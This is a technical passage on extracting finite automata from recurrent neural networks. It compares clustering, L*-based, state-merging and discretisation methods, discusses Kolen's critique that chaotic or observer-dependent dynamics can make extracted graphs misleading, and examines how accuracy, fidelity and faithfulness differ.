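The smallest change is to replace k-means with a clustering method in which the number of clusters depends on how densely the vectors are packed. DBSCAN, which Martin Ester and colleagues introduced in 1996, takes a radius ε and a minimum count m instead. A vector is a core vector if at least m vectors, counting itself, lie within ε of it. Core vectors within ε of each other belong to the same cluster. Any other vector joins the cluster of a core vector within ε, or is labelled "noise" if there isn't one.

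This works well on the earlier example with a broad state P and two tight states, Q at 0.80 and R at 0.90, where k-means failed when given the true number of states. With m = 5, DBSCAN finds these three groups at any radius from 0.003 to just under 0.1. But at a radius of 0.1, it merges Q and R too, and an analyst who doesn't know the states has no obvious reason to prefer 0.05 to 0.15.

DBSCAN does worse than k-means when there is no gap between states. In the earlier example, where values are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the state changes at 0.2, ten k-means clusters were enough to separate the two states. DBSCAN can't separate them because, with no gap at 0.2, any radius is either large enough to link all the values into one cluster or so small that they are all noise. Noise is also awkward in a state graph, because a vector without a cluster has no node.

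Mean shift fixes a distance, called the bandwidth, instead of the number of clusters. It repeatedly moves each vector to the average of the stored vectors within that distance, and vectors that end up in the same place form a cluster. A smaller bandwidth generally gives more clusters. Muškardin and colleagues obtained near-perfect separation with mean shift, using an average of 391 clusters per network.

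Both methods still group vectors by distance alone. To find out whether two hidden states are equivalent, an analyst has to compare what the network does after each one.

### Learning states from questions about strings

The L* algorithm, which Dana Angluin published in 1987, learns a DFA without using hidden states. It relies on a "teacher" that answers membership queries about whether a given string is in an unknown regular language, and equivalence queries about whether a proposed DFA is correct for that language. If the DFA is incorrect, the teacher must supply a counterexample, which is a string that the DFA misclassifies.

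L* keeps a table with prefixes as rows and suffixes as columns. Each entry is the teacher's answer for the prefix followed by the suffix. The version that Weiss and colleagues describe works as follows:

1. Start with the empty string as the only prefix and the only suffix.
2. Extend each prefix by each symbol and fill in a row for the result. If the row differs from all existing rows, add the extended prefix to the table. Repeat until no new rows appear.
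3. Build a DFA with one state per row. The arrow from a prefix on a symbol leads to the state whose row matches that of the extended prefix. A state is accepting if the teacher accepts its prefix.
4. Ask the teacher whether the DFA is correct. If it isn't, use the counterexample to find a suffix that separates two prefixes the DFA treats as the same state. Add this suffix as a column and go back to step 2.

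For grammar 4, "no 000 anywhere", the teacher accepts the empty string, 0 and 1. Their rows match, so the first DFA has a single state and accepts everything. If the teacher returns 000 as a counterexample, L* adds the suffix 00 as a column. The prefix 0 then gets its own state, separate from the empty prefix, because the teacher rejects 000 but accepts 00.

The new DFA has two states, but both are accepting, so 000 is still a counterexample. This time it exposes a difference between 0 and 00, because adding one more 0 gives 00 and 000. With the suffix 0 as a third column, the table is complete:

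| Prefix | Nothing added | 0 added | 00 added | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty | accept | accept | accept | A |
| 0 | accept | accept | reject | B |
| 00 | accept | reject | reject | C |
| 000 | reject | reject | reject | D |

These are the four states of the textbook automaton, and L* found them without being given the number in advance. Whenever two rows differ, some column contains a continuation that the teacher accepts after one prefix and rejects after the other. The two prefixes therefore fail the Myhill–Nerode test, so L* never proposes more states than the smallest DFA for the teacher's language has. Clustering has no such limit, because one wrong transition can leave an extra state that minimisation can't remove.

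### Using the network as the teacher

Weiss and colleagues use a trained network as the teacher. The analyst can easily answer a membership query by running the string through the network. Equivalence queries are harder, because nobody can compare a DFA with a network on every string. Testing random strings can find counterexamples, but this may take very long if the DFA and the network rarely disagree.

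Their solution is to divide the space of hidden states into cells, which gives a second, cruder automaton for the same network. They explore this automaton and the DFA from L* in parallel, starting from $h_0$ and trying short strings first. At each step they note which DFA state goes with the current cell. Two kinds of conflict can occur.

In the simpler kind, either the network or the DFA accepts a string that the other rejects. L* then uses that string as a counterexample to improve the DFA.

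The other kind occurs when two strings $w_1$ and $w_2$ lead to the same cell but to different DFA states. The DFA is minimal, so there must be a suffix $s$ that it accepts from one of these states and rejects from the other. Weiss and colleagues run $w_1 s$ and $w_2 s$ through the network. If the network classifies either string differently from the DFA, they return that string as a counterexample. If both classifications match, the DFA correctly separates the two prefixes and the cell is too coarse, so they split the cell and restart the exploration.

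Suppose, for grammar 4, that the prefixes 0 and 00 lead to the same cell but to different DFA states, B and C. The suffix 0 separates these states, so the method tests the strings 00 and 000. If the network accepts 00 and rejects 000, the method splits the cell. If the network accepts both, it hasn't learned the rule properly, and the method returns 000 to L* as a counterexample.

The method splits a cell by training a support vector machine, a classifier fitted to leave as much room as possible on both sides of its boundary. The boundary, which can be curved, separates the hidden state that caused the conflict from the others in the cell. Each such split adds exactly one cell.

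The exploration starts with every hidden state in one cell, which makes it easy to accept a DFA that is far too small. Weiss and colleagues take two precautions against this. They supply one string that the network accepts and one that it rejects, as possible counterexamples for every proposed DFA. They also make the first split much more drastic than the later ones, cutting the space along the d hidden values in which the conflicting vectors differ most. This gives up to $2^d$ cells, or 1,024 with the d = 10 they used in all their experiments.

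If the exploration finishes without a conflict, the method accepts the DFA, but this doesn't guarantee that the DFA and the network agree on every string. If the exploration doesn't finish within a time limit, the method returns the last DFA that L* proposed.

### How it compared with k-means

On the seven Tomita grammars, this method extracted the correct automaton from each network, a GRU with two layers of 100 units, in under two seconds. Weiss and colleagues then generated 54 random automata with five or ten states, trained a GRU or an LSTM on each, and limited each extraction to 30 seconds. In 36 of the 54 cases, the extracted automaton accepted exactly the language the network had been trained on.

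One of two harder tasks used to compare L* with k-means was recognising balanced brackets with letters mixed in, which a finite automaton can do only up to a fixed nesting depth. With a limit of 400 seconds, L* reached a depth of 8 for both a GRU and an LSTM, and its automata agreed with the networks on 99.98% of the training strings. K-means, with up to 100 clusters, only produced automata that were almost correct up to depth 3.

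The value of k wasn't the bottleneck here. An automaton for brackets up to depth 8 needs ten states, one for each number of open brackets from 0 to 8 and one for strings that have already gone wrong. A hundred clusters would be plenty if they fell in the right places. (The k-means baseline was Weiss and colleagues' own simple implementation, so a more careful one might have done better.)

The other task was recognising simple email addresses. K-means, again with up to 100 clusters, gave an automaton that rejected every string. L* also failed. After 178 seconds it produced a 134-state automaton that did little better than chance on the training strings, and the search then timed out. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small DFA could represent this network, which accepted "25.net" as an email address despite perfect scores in training and testing.

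The comparison favours L* over k-means when the network behaves like a small automaton, at least on inputs up to some length. Otherwise both methods fail, k-means by returning a small wrong graph and L* by returning a large one.

### What the time limit decides

Weiss and colleagues say that their method needs little or no tuning, and they used the same first split throughout. But the depth of this split can matter in the same way as k. One of the LSTMs had learned a language with a five-state automaton, and the extraction stopped at an automaton with two states. They suggest a deeper first split when sampling shows that the automaton is too simple, which means choosing the depth by looking at the result, much like trying another k.

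The time limit can matter even more. In another experiment, a two-layer LSTM learned to accept strings that contain the digits 1 to 5 in ascending order, with letters in between. After 9.5 seconds, L* produced the correct automaton for this language, which has seven states. After another 85 seconds, the search found that the network also accepted "aca11", which contains no 2, 3, 4 or 5. More counterexamples followed, and after 400 seconds the automaton had 118 states.

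An analyst who limited the extraction to one minute would have reported a seven-state machine for this network. The larger machine is the better description, since it agreed with the network on more than 99.9% of sampled strings of every length, but it is much harder to read. The extraction also hadn't finished when it produced the larger machine.

L* is sensitive to the network's rare mistakes because it treats every answer the network gives as part of the language to be learned. It has to add states to reproduce rare behaviour, which k-means with majority arrows drops. K-means is therefore preferable if the analyst wants the rule the network mostly follows, and L* if the analyst wants a full account of the network's answers.

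### Flat cuts and a k-means start

Wickramasinghe, Howe and Daviaud, in *Extracting deterministic finite automata from RNNs via hyperplane partitioning and learning*, simplify the way cells are split. When hidden states $h_1$ and $h_2$ need to be in different cells, they cut the cell with a hyperplane, the flat boundary that is halfway between them:

$$z = h_2 - h_1, \qquad m = \frac{h_1 + h_2}{2}, \qquad z \cdot (h - m) = 0$$

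A vector $h$ goes into one new cell or the other depending on whether $z \cdot (h - m)$ is positive. This groups each vector with the nearer of $h_1$ and $h_2$, as k-means would if they were its two centroids. Unlike k-means, the method splits the cell only because these two hidden states led to a conflict.

The networks were small LSTMs and GRUs with 16 hidden units, trained on the Tomita grammars and 20 other regular languages. Extraction stopped after 10 seconds, after more than ten splits without a new counterexample, or after trying strings more than five symbols longer than the last counterexample without finding another, whichever came first. For 25 of the 27 LSTMs and 23 of the 27 GRUs, the extracted automaton agreed with the network on every test string.

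The worst result came when extraction ran out of time on the language of strings whose fifth symbol from the end is a 1. A DFA for this language needs 32 states because it has to remember the last five symbols. At the 10-second limit, the automaton for the LSTM had 28 states and agreed with the network on only 68% of strings.

Wickramasinghe and colleagues also tried starting from k-means clusters instead of a single cell, hoping to save time. They chose k with the elbow method. Starting from clusters reduced the number of splits, but the clustering itself took time, and overall there was no significant difference in speed (p = 0.97).

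Their tables show that starting with too few clusters did almost no damage, though the paper doesn't discuss this. The elbow method always chose between two and five clusters, which equalled the number of states in the final automaton for only 5 of the 27 LSTMs and was too low for 21 of them. Yet the final automaton had the same number of states with and without the k-means start in 26 of the 27 cases. In a plain k-means extraction, those low values of k would have made a correct graph impossible. They did little damage here because later splits could correct the partition and L* supplied the states.

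The states of an L* automaton are groups of prefixes with the same answers, and they needn't correspond to regions of the hidden space. The cells only help to find counterexamples. Wickramasinghe and colleagues say that their automaton captures how the network maps inputs to outputs, but not necessarily the network's exact internal behaviour. Someone who wants to know how the hidden states are organised needs a method that records which hidden vectors belong to each node.

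### Merging the nodes of a tree

Merrill and Tsilivis designed a method that starts with as many nodes as possible and merges them.

They run a sample of strings through the network and build a prefix tree, which has one node for each prefix, as in the earlier case where every vector had its own cluster. Each node carries the network's answer and its hidden state for that prefix. Two nodes merge if they meet both of these conditions:

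1. The network gives the same answer at both.
2. Their hidden states h and h′ point in nearly the same direction, so that

$$\cos(h, h') = \frac{h \cdot h'}{\lVert h \rVert\,\lVert h' \rVert} > 1 - \kappa$$

The merged node keeps all the arrows of the two original nodes. Merging a node with one of its ancestors creates a loop, which lets the graph handle strings longer than those in the sample. When no more pairs qualify, the method minimises the resulting graph.

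The threshold κ takes the place of k. Merrill and Tsilivis set it to 0.01, which allows an angle of up to about 8 degrees between the vectors. They compare values on grammar 2 (10 repeated any number of times). At κ = 0.5, too many nodes merged and the automaton accepted only the empty string. At 0.4, it was nearly minimal. At 0.01, it was correct but had many redundant states, which minimisation reduced to two, not counting the state for strings that have already failed. A small κ, like a large k, leaves surplus states for minimisation to remove. But if κ is so small that nothing merges, the result is still the original tree, which can't generalise.

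Unlike k, the threshold has some theoretical backing. In a "saturated" network, every tanh unit is at either −1 or 1. If two such hidden states differ in even one of 100 units, their cosine is at most 0.98. Any κ below 0.02 therefore keeps them apart. Real networks are only approximately saturated. Merrill and Tsilivis prove that the threshold still works if

$$\sqrt{\kappa} < \sqrt{2}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} - \epsilon\right)$$

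where d is the number of hidden units and ε is the largest distance between a hidden state, scaled to length 1, and its saturated version, scaled the same way. For d = 100 and κ = 0.01, this allows an ε of up to about 0.03. They didn't check whether their networks met this condition, because a very small κ followed by minimisation worked well enough.

With 300 strings of ten symbols, the comparison with k-means at k = 20 came out as follows, averaged over five samples of strings:

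| Tomita grammar | State merging | k-means, k = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | 100% | 100% |
| 7 | 99.62% | 57.35% |

Merging recovered the exact automaton for grammar 7 in three of the five runs. The methods did equally well on the other six languages, so the case for merging rests on one grammar. Merrill and Tsilivis don't explain the difference on grammar 7. It may be because their rule compares two vectors at a time, so unlike k-means, it doesn't favour states that the strings visit often.

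Some languages needed far fewer strings than others. About 25 were enough for grammar 5, but for grammar 7 the smallest correct automaton first appeared at 135 strings, and even 500 didn't produce it every time. For grammar 6, networks trained for 2 and 20 passes were both perfectly accurate, but the one trained for 20 passes needed much less data for a correct extraction. This fits van Rossem and Saxe's finding that training itself merges hidden states.

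The merging rule uses cosine similarity, which ignores the length of a vector, so it treats (0.1, 0.1) and (0.9, 0.9) as identical. It also doesn't check where the two nodes lead. If they lead to different nodes on the same symbol, the merged node has two arrows for that symbol, and the graph is no longer deterministic. A standard method can convert this graph into a DFA, but the DFA accepts a string if any of the possible paths accepts it, so a bad merge can make it accept strings it should reject. The merged node also keeps only one of the two original hidden states, so the order of merging can affect the result.

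### Extending the merging method to numbers as inputs

A prefix tree needs a limited set of input symbols, because otherwise few strings share a prefix. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle, 2025) adapts the method to networks that read real numbers. The arrows in its graph are labelled with intervals instead of single symbols, and the analyst divides the possible inputs into a finite number of classes beforehand.

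For example, they turned grammar 4 into a rule against three negative numbers in a row, with inputs between −10 and 10. If the classes are "negative" and "not negative", the sequences (1.4, −1.07) and (3.39, −3.2) follow the same path through the tree. The interval on each arrow grows to cover the numbers seen there, and each node stores a box that contains all its hidden states. Nodes then merge if they have the same output and the centres of their boxes are similar enough.

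The automata had 100% fidelity for all seven Tomita grammars and for all seven versions with real numbers. These are easy cases because the definitions of the languages make the right input classes obvious. If the classes are too coarse, two sequences can follow the same path through the automaton but get different outputs from the network. Slimi and colleagues recommend checking for this and trying finer classes if it happens. The analyst may therefore have to guess the number of input classes instead of the number of states.

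### Splitting until every arrow is certain

CrySSMEx (Crystallizing Substochastic Sequential Machine Extractor), which Henrik Jacobsson introduced in 2006, both splits and merges clusters, using recorded moves to decide where. *Automated Abstraction of Dynamic Neural Systems for Natural Language Processing*, by Jacobsson, Frank and Federici, describes a version in which each node has its own output, as in the state graphs discussed so far.

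The procedure starts with a single node that contains every hidden state. If a node's members have different outputs, it splits the node by output. If they agree on the output but move to different nodes on the same symbol, it splits them by destination. Where several symbols are ambiguous, it uses the one with the highest entropy:

$$H(i,a) = -\sum_j p_{ij}(a)\,\log_2 p_{ij}(a)$$

Here $p_{ij}(a)$ is the share of recorded moves from node i on symbol a that lead to node j. The entropy is 0 if all of these moves lead to the same node. After each round of splits, the procedure merges nodes that no recorded continuation distinguishes. It stops when every node has one output and at most one destination for each symbol.

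For a network that has learned grammar 4 perfectly, three rounds should be enough. The first splits the states by output, which separates the rejecting state D from the rest. The second separates C, because on a 0 some members of the accepting node move to D and others don't. The third separates B from A by the same test. CrySSMEx would also repair the earlier three-cluster graph for grammar 4 by splitting its mixed cluster, because the moves on 0 from that cluster have an entropy of 0.92.

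In effect, CrySSMEx looks for a consistent partition, in which all states in a cell have the same output and move to the same next cell when given the same input. But it can only test the partition on the recorded transitions, and it does so without discounting any of them.

Jacobsson and colleagues applied it to a network with 1,000 recurrent units that predicted the next word in artificial English sentences. They recorded 200 sentences of the same form, such as "boys that see girl like woman". The graph grew from one node to five after the first round and seven after the second, and it took 38 rounds to become deterministic. The small early graphs were informative, showing for instance that the network almost always predicted "that" after a noun, which is grammatical. The later graphs described the network more accurately but were very hard to read.

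Part of this growth came from sparse data. CrySSMEx makes no allowance for moves that occurred only once, and many nodes in the later graphs were based on few recorded moves. Even in the seven-node graph, one arrow was there only because of the last sentence in the sample. An analyst can stop after a few rounds to get a smaller graph, but the number of rounds then controls the graph's size, as k would. The paper has no comparison with k-means.

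Missing moves can cause the opposite problem by making nodes that are really different merge, because a node with no recorded moves out of it can't be told apart from any other node with the same output.

AdaAX (Hong, Segre and Wang, 2022) also forms its states during extraction. It starts with small groups of hidden states and gradually merges them, which lets the user trade fidelity for a smaller automaton.

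### Making the network discrete

Clustering would be unnecessary if the network had only a few possible hidden states. Zeng and colleagues trained such networks by rounding the hidden values at each step during training, which also kept the networks stable on long strings.

Rounding makes gradient descent difficult because the rounding function is flat everywhere except at its jump, so its slope is zero and doesn't show how to change the weights. In the journal version of their work, *Learning finite state machines with self-clustering recurrent networks* (1993), the network passes on the rounded values, but the learning rule calculates the gradient as if they came from a smooth sigmoid function. This gradient isn't correct, but it usually points in a useful direction. The networks learned automata about as well as the original ones.

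If each hidden unit can take only two values, a network with N hidden units has at most $2^N$ hidden states. The network's size therefore sets the maximum number of states, and training determines how many of them the network uses.

In *A Unified Gradient-Descent/Clustering Architecture for Finite State Machine Induction*, Das and Mozer combine an ordinary recurrent network with a clustering step that runs while the network learns. Their architecture, DOLCE, treats each hidden state as a noisy copy of one of a finite set of discrete states and tries to recover that discrete state. Clustering during training doesn't automatically remove the need to specify k, though, and a later method of this kind assumed that the number of states was known.

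These methods are useful to someone who wants a network that is easy to turn into an automaton, but they don't explain an existing network. Retraining that network with rounded values produces a different network, and the graph describes the new one. Rounding the existing network without retraining isn't an option either, because Zeng and colleagues found that this reduces accuracy.

### The choices side by side

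| Method | What the analyst sets instead of k | When it stops |
|---|---|---|
| DBSCAN | a radius and a minimum count | every vector is in a cluster or is noise |
| Mean shift | a bandwidth | the vectors stop moving |
| L* with curved splits (Weiss and colleagues) | the depth of the first split (10), two example strings and a time limit (30 or 400 seconds) | the DFA and the partition no longer conflict, or time runs out |
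| L* with flat splits (Wickramasinghe and colleagues) | limits on string length, on splits without a counterexample and on time (10 seconds) | no conflict remains, or it reaches one of the limits |
| State merging (Merrill and Tsilivis) | a similarity threshold (κ = 0.01) and a sample of strings | no two nodes are similar enough to merge |
| Merging with intervals (Slimi and colleagues) | a similarity threshold and a division of the inputs into classes | no two nodes are similar enough to merge |
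| CrySSMEx (Jacobsson and colleagues) | a sample of strings and, for a smaller graph, the number of rounds | the graph is deterministic on the sample |
| Rounding during training (Zeng and colleagues) | the number of hidden units | training ends |

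## Can a tidy graph come from a network that is not a finite-state machine?

Every method in the table above returns a finite graph, even if the network's hidden states don't fall into a finite number of equivalent groups. Kolen warned in *Fool's Gold* (1993) that researchers could therefore mistake an artifact of the extraction for a description of the network. The first argument concerns networks in which tiny differences between hidden states grow until they change the output, and the second concerns the analyst's freedom to choose which regions count as states.

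### Nearby hidden states that separate

Clustering assumes that hidden states close together now will behave alike later. Kolen gives a counterexample, a network with three hidden units and no input, so each hidden state depends only on the one before it. The network outputs A if the first unit is below zero and B otherwise. Kolen placed 1,000 hidden states within a ball of radius 0.01 and updated each one 50 times.

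| Updates | Position of the 1,000 points | Outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | inside the small ball | all A |
| 1 | still close together, in another part of the space | all B |
| 7 | on both sides of the output boundary for the first time | A and B |
| 10 | stretched out, but all on one side again | all A |
| 17 | starting to spread along a sheet | A and B |
| 50 | spread over the whole attractor | A and B |

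The attractor is the region where the hidden states eventually stay. An analyst who compared the outputs only after 10 updates would have found no difference between the points.

Sensitivity to initial conditions, where small differences between states grow over time, is one of the defining features of chaos. If those differences affect the output, no finite partition of the states can represent the network exactly. However small a cell is, some of its states eventually give different outputs from others, so they are not equivalent. The same input can also lead from one cell to several others, which makes the network look random although it is deterministic. Kolen adds that it is very difficult to tell a random system with few states from a deterministic one with many.

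The example shows that such networks exist, but not how common they are. Kolen specified the weights directly and didn't train the network on a language.

### How many steps k cells can predict

One of Kolen's other examples makes it possible to calculate what a larger k achieves. Suppose a single hidden value x lies between 0 and 1, and each update doubles it and drops the whole-number part:

$$x \mapsto 2x \bmod 1$$

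Let the output be L if x is below 0.5 and R otherwise. (Kolen divides the range into three output regions, but two make the arithmetic simpler.) Starting from exactly 1/3, the value alternates between 1/3 and 2/3 forever. A starting value just 0.001 higher gives the same outputs at first:

| Update | Starting from 1/3 | Starting from 1/3 + 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 (L) | 0.334 (L) |
| 4 | 0.333 (L) | 0.349 (L) |
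| 6 | 0.333 (L) | 0.397 (L) |
| 7 | 0.667 (R) | 0.795 (R) |
| 8 | 0.333 (L) | 0.589 (R) |

Now divide the range into k equal cells, as k-means would if the values were evenly spread. Two values in the same cell differ by at most 1/k, and each update doubles their difference. After t updates, the values that started in one cell cover a stretch of length $2^t/k$. They cover the whole range when

$$\frac{2^t}{k} = 1, \qquad \text{so} \qquad t = \log_2 k$$

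After that, the starting cell gives no information about where the value is. This takes about ten steps with 1,000 cells and about twenty with a million. Fifty steps would require roughly $10^{15}$ cells. With more hidden units, the same number of cells covers fewer steps. In three dimensions, 1,000 equal cubes have sides a tenth as long as the space, so they allow only about three steps if distances double at each step.

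A larger k doesn't make the arrows any more certain either. At every k, half of each cell's members move into one cell and half into another. In a network with a finite set of well-separated states, by contrast, all of a cell's members move into the same cell once k is large enough.

The finished graph can still look tidy. Take k = 4 and number the cells from left to right. Values in cell 2 move to cell 3 or 4, and values in cell 3 move to cell 1 or 2. Suppose 51 of 100 recorded moves from cell 2 go to cell 3, and 52 of 100 from cell 3 go to cell 2. If the start state is cell 2, the majority rule gives a two-state machine that alternates between L and R forever. This output is correct if the starting value is exactly 1/3. For a typical starting value, the network's outputs behave like fair coin tosses, so the graph's output is right about half the time in the long run.

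### The same motion with two regions or three

Kolen's second argument doesn't need chaos. It uses a white dot on a turning bicycle wheel. An observer checks the dot at regular intervals and writes r if it is in the right half and l if it is in the left. If a full turn takes 10.7 intervals, the dot spends 5.35 intervals in each half, so each run of letters is five or six letters long. Kolen treats a run of r's followed by a run of l's as a sentence. This wheel produces three sentences: five r's and five l's, five r's and six l's, and six r's and five l's.

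A finite automaton can easily recognise three sentences, so Kolen collects the sentences from many wheels that turn at different speeds. In the combined language, the runs of r's and l's can have any length, but the numbers of each in a sentence differ by at most one. As with balanced brackets, a machine needs a stack to check this, so the language is context-free.

Then the observer divides the circle into three regions, r, c and l. The same wheels now produce sentences with three runs whose lengths differ by at most one. A single stack can't compare three unlimited counts, so this language is not context-free. It belongs to a larger class, the context-sensitive languages.

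Kolen and Pollack (1993), in *Apparent Computational Complexity in Physical Systems*, obtained both languages from a single system, a rotating point whose speed drifts chaotically, rather than from a collection of wheels. They conclude that the complexity class depends on the observer as well as the system. The number of apparent states also depends on both. For example, a rock never changes state at an everyday level of description, but it passes through a huge number of states at the level of atoms.

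For state graphs, this means that changing k may change the character of the sequence of cluster labels, so an analyst can't tell from the labels alone whether a network contains a stack. But the choice of k doesn't determine which language a trained network accepts, because the network's accept or reject output is the same whatever k is. The wheel has no such independent output, only the letters that the observer assigns.

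Some divisions into regions are better than others. Splitting the wheel into halves does not give a consistent partition, because some points in the right half are still there at the next check and others have crossed to the left half. Any two consistent partitions of a network's hidden states produce graphs that accept the same language, so minimising those graphs gives the same DFA.

When a network's output isn't a simple yes or no, researchers can choose how finely to classify it. The word-prediction network that Jacobsson and colleagues studied had 30 output units, one for each word. They reduced each prediction to the class of the word whose unit was most active, such as "noun" or "plural verb", which left five possible outputs. Keeping all 30 could have forced the extraction to separate states that it could merge with only five classes.

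### How far the replies go

Kolen accepts extraction only when an engineer wants an automaton and throws the network away afterwards, since the network's actual dynamics may not matter in that case. Kolen compares this to interior methods in linear programming, which reach a solution by moving through the inside of the space of possible solutions instead of along its edges. This argument justifies extraction for Omlin and Giles, who wanted the grammar, but not for someone who wants to explain the network.

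Jacobsson (2006), in *Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, calls the critique justified but argues that, since these methods always produce a finite machine, researchers should ask how well it approximates the network. Jacobsson leaves open whether a measure of fidelity could distinguish errors caused by a poor partition from those caused by a network whose language isn't regular.

Wang and colleagues tested ten random starting vectors per grammar to answer Kolen. At small k, they couldn't tell whether the starting vector or k influenced the graphs more. The starting vector made less difference at larger k, so they concluded that a sufficiently large k "can offset the impact of initial states".

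This experiment doesn't test what Kolen described. Kolen compared nearby hidden states in one network with fixed weights, whereas Wang and colleagues trained a separate network for each starting vector, so training could adapt the weights to that vector. All ten networks could learn the language even if each was sensitive to small disturbances. A direct test would be to change a trained network's hidden state slightly, feed the same symbols to the original and the altered copy, and record when their outputs first differ.

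Still, their results are indirect evidence against strong chaos in these networks. Many of their graphs had no more than 15 clusters and agreed with the network on every test string, the longest of which had 15 symbols. For the doubling map, 15 cells would be enough for only about four steps.

The evidence from longer strings is mixed. For grammar 5, the fully trained networks classified every sampled 200-symbol string correctly. For grammar 3, networks trained for 50, 60 and 70 passes classified 100%, 96% and 86% of sampled 200-symbol strings correctly. Drift like that in Zeng and colleagues' networks could explain the grammar 3 errors, but Wang and colleagues didn't test for it.

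The experiment also included only networks that had learned their languages, and Marzouk warns that the way researchers train the networks biases any experimental test of extraction. The reply is therefore reasonable for networks that have successfully learned a regular language, at the string lengths tested. It doesn't cover chaotic networks or tasks for which no finite automaton is correct. (Casey's theorem doesn't cover these cases either.)

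### Testing whether a network's language is regular

Even a network trained on examples from a regular language may learn something else. Blair and Pollack tested this with second-order networks that had two hidden units and 17 adjustable numbers, including the starting vector. They trained one network on each of Tomita's original data sets, which contain only 15 to 24 strings.

In its ideal form, their procedure splits regions by output and then by destination, as CrySSMEx does, until each region has exactly one arrow for each symbol. But it covers every hidden state the network can reach, not just a recorded sample.

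If the procedure stops, the partition is consistent and the graph matches the network on every string. The graph is then a finite automaton for the network's language, so the procedure can't stop if that language isn't regular. On the doubling map with a typical starting value, it would produce 2, 4, 8, then 16 regions, and continue without end.

Blair and Pollack couldn't calculate the regions exactly, so they rounded each hidden state to the nearest point on a grid. A grid has finitely many points, so the procedure always stops, even if the network is not a finite-state machine. (Every network on a digital computer also has finitely many states, but 100 hidden values of 32 bits each allow up to $2^{3200}$ of them.) They therefore ran the procedure on two grids, one of 200 × 200 points and one of 500 × 500, and compared the sizes of the largest machines. Similar sizes suggest that the language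 is regular, and a much larger machine on the finer grid suggests that it is not.

| Tomita grammar | Passes through the training data | States, 200 × 200 grid | States, 500 × 500 grid | States in the smallest DFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 600 | 341 | 881 | 3 |
| 3 | 400 | 272 | 808 | 5 |
| 4 | 200 | 2,052 | 7,248 | 4 |
| 4 | 400 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 800 | 21 | 7 | 4 |
| 6 | 200 | 7,123 | 39,200 | 3 |
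| 6 | 600 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 600 | 264 | 806 | 5 |

When all seven networks had learned their training strings, five appeared to have learned non-regular languages. With more training, the languages learned by the networks for grammars 4 and 6 became regular, but the other three were still non-regular after 10,000 passes. Many languages fit so few training strings, and Blair and Pollack suggest that a non-regular one may be easier for a small network to learn. Larger training sets might prevent this, so these proportions may not apply to the networks of Wang and colleagues.

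The change can be sudden. After 371 passes, the grammar 4 network gave a machine with 2,564 states on the finer grid. One pass later, it gave the correct four-state automaton, though the weights had moved by a total distance of only 0.004. The network had already learned its training strings, so its accuracy on them did not indicate that the change was coming.

A network can yield a small state machine even when its hidden states don't appear to form clusters. The grammar 5 network's hidden states looked scattered, but the finer grid gave a machine with seven states. The coarser grid gave 21, so a low resolution can also add unnecessary states.

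A non-regular network can still follow some simple rules. The early machines for the network trained on grammar 2 (10 repeated any number of times) showed that the network rejected every string ending in 1 and accepted every non-empty repetition of 10. The machines justified these conclusions because they included every move between regions. A graph that keeps only majority moves can't justify them, because a dropped move might lead to an exception.

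Blair and Pollack present the growth test as strong evidence, not proof, and they don't claim that it is efficient for larger networks. For ten hidden units, a grid with 200 points per axis would have about $10^{23}$ points.

Extraction from recorded hidden states avoids this grid. Jacobsson found that CrySSMEx extracted a fairly small machine from a network with 1,000 recurrent units, but enormous machines from chaotic systems with a single variable. Only the amount of data limited the size of those enormous machines.

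### Checking growth with k-means

The sweep over k described earlier records how many states remain after minimisation. If this number keeps growing as k increases, even though every arrow is backed by many recorded moves, the network's language may not be regular.

If the strings are short, the number of states can stop growing even when the network is not a finite-state machine. Suppose a network recognises balanced brackets of any depth, which no finite automaton can do. A balanced string of up to 15 symbols has at most seven brackets open at once, so an automaton with nine states can classify every string of that length correctly. It needs one state for each number of open brackets from 0 to 7, and one for strings that can no longer be balanced within 15 symbols. The count could therefore level off at nine however large k gets. With strings of up to 31 symbols, it would level off at 17.

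The analyst should therefore repeat the sweep over k with longer strings. The analyst should also report the share of moves that the majority rule drops, because a chaotic network can give a small graph in which nearly half the moves are missing. If the state count levels off at the same value for both string lengths and almost no moves are dropped, the network probably behaves like a finite automaton, at least up to the longer length.

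## What evidence shows that a graph is faithful to its network?

Even if a network behaves like a finite automaton, a particular graph may not describe it. A graph with high fidelity gives the same answers as the network, including the wrong ones. For the graph to be faithful, its states and arrows must also describe how the network computes those answers.

### Accuracy, fidelity and faithfulness in one network

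In the grammar 4 experiment by Wang and colleagues, the graph changed between 30 and 40 passes through the training data. It then gave the right answer on all 100,000 random strings of 200 symbols, while the network was still wrong on nearly all of them. The graph's fidelity on these strings therefore fell from at least 99.3% to 0.97%, although the network's answers had hardly changed.

The graph's perfect score is weak evidence even of accuracy. Only about 6 in 100 million random strings of this length avoid 000, so the correct answer was almost certainly "reject" for every string in the sample, and a graph that rejected everything would also have scored 100%.

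If the graph had been the correct four-state automaton, it would have agreed with the network on all the short test strings, which the network classified correctly after 40 passes, but it would not have been faithful. About 68% of random strings contain 000 within their first 15 symbols, and the network should reject those prefixes if it handles them as well as it handled the test strings. By the 200th symbol, it accepted 99% of the strings, so its answer must have changed from "reject" to "accept" on about two thirds of them. The automaton can't do this, because both arrows from its rejecting state D lead back to D.

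Some papers report the two accuracies but not the fidelity. If the graph is right on a share a of the strings and the network on a share b of the same strings, the fidelity F must satisfy

$$|a + b - 1| \;\le\; F \;\le\; 1 - |a - b|$$

When the network makes no mistakes, the graph's fidelity equals its accuracy. Otherwise, the accuracies of the graph and the network only limit fidelity to a range, which can be wide. For grammar 5 after 650 passes, the graph was right on 67% of the long strings and the network on 30%, so the fidelity could have been anything from 3% to 63%.

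### Incorrect graphs that beat their networks

Wang and colleagues also trained two networks with only nine hidden units, one on grammar 3 and one on grammar 4. Both networks classified every test string correctly, but their graphs scored only 93% and 98%. The researchers then used test sets of 100,000 longer strings, with lengths from 20 to 200. As the strings got longer, the networks made more mistakes and the graphs made fewer, until the incorrect graphs were more accurate than the networks.

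Their explanation is that longer random strings are more likely to break the rule. The networks wrongly accepted many of these strings. The incorrect graphs rejected most of them because their languages overlapped heavily with the correct ones. For grammar 4, a graph with a single rejecting state would do very well on such a test:

| String length | Accuracy of a graph that rejects everything |
|---|---|
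| 20 | 78.7% |
| 50 | 98.3% |
| 100 | 99.97% |
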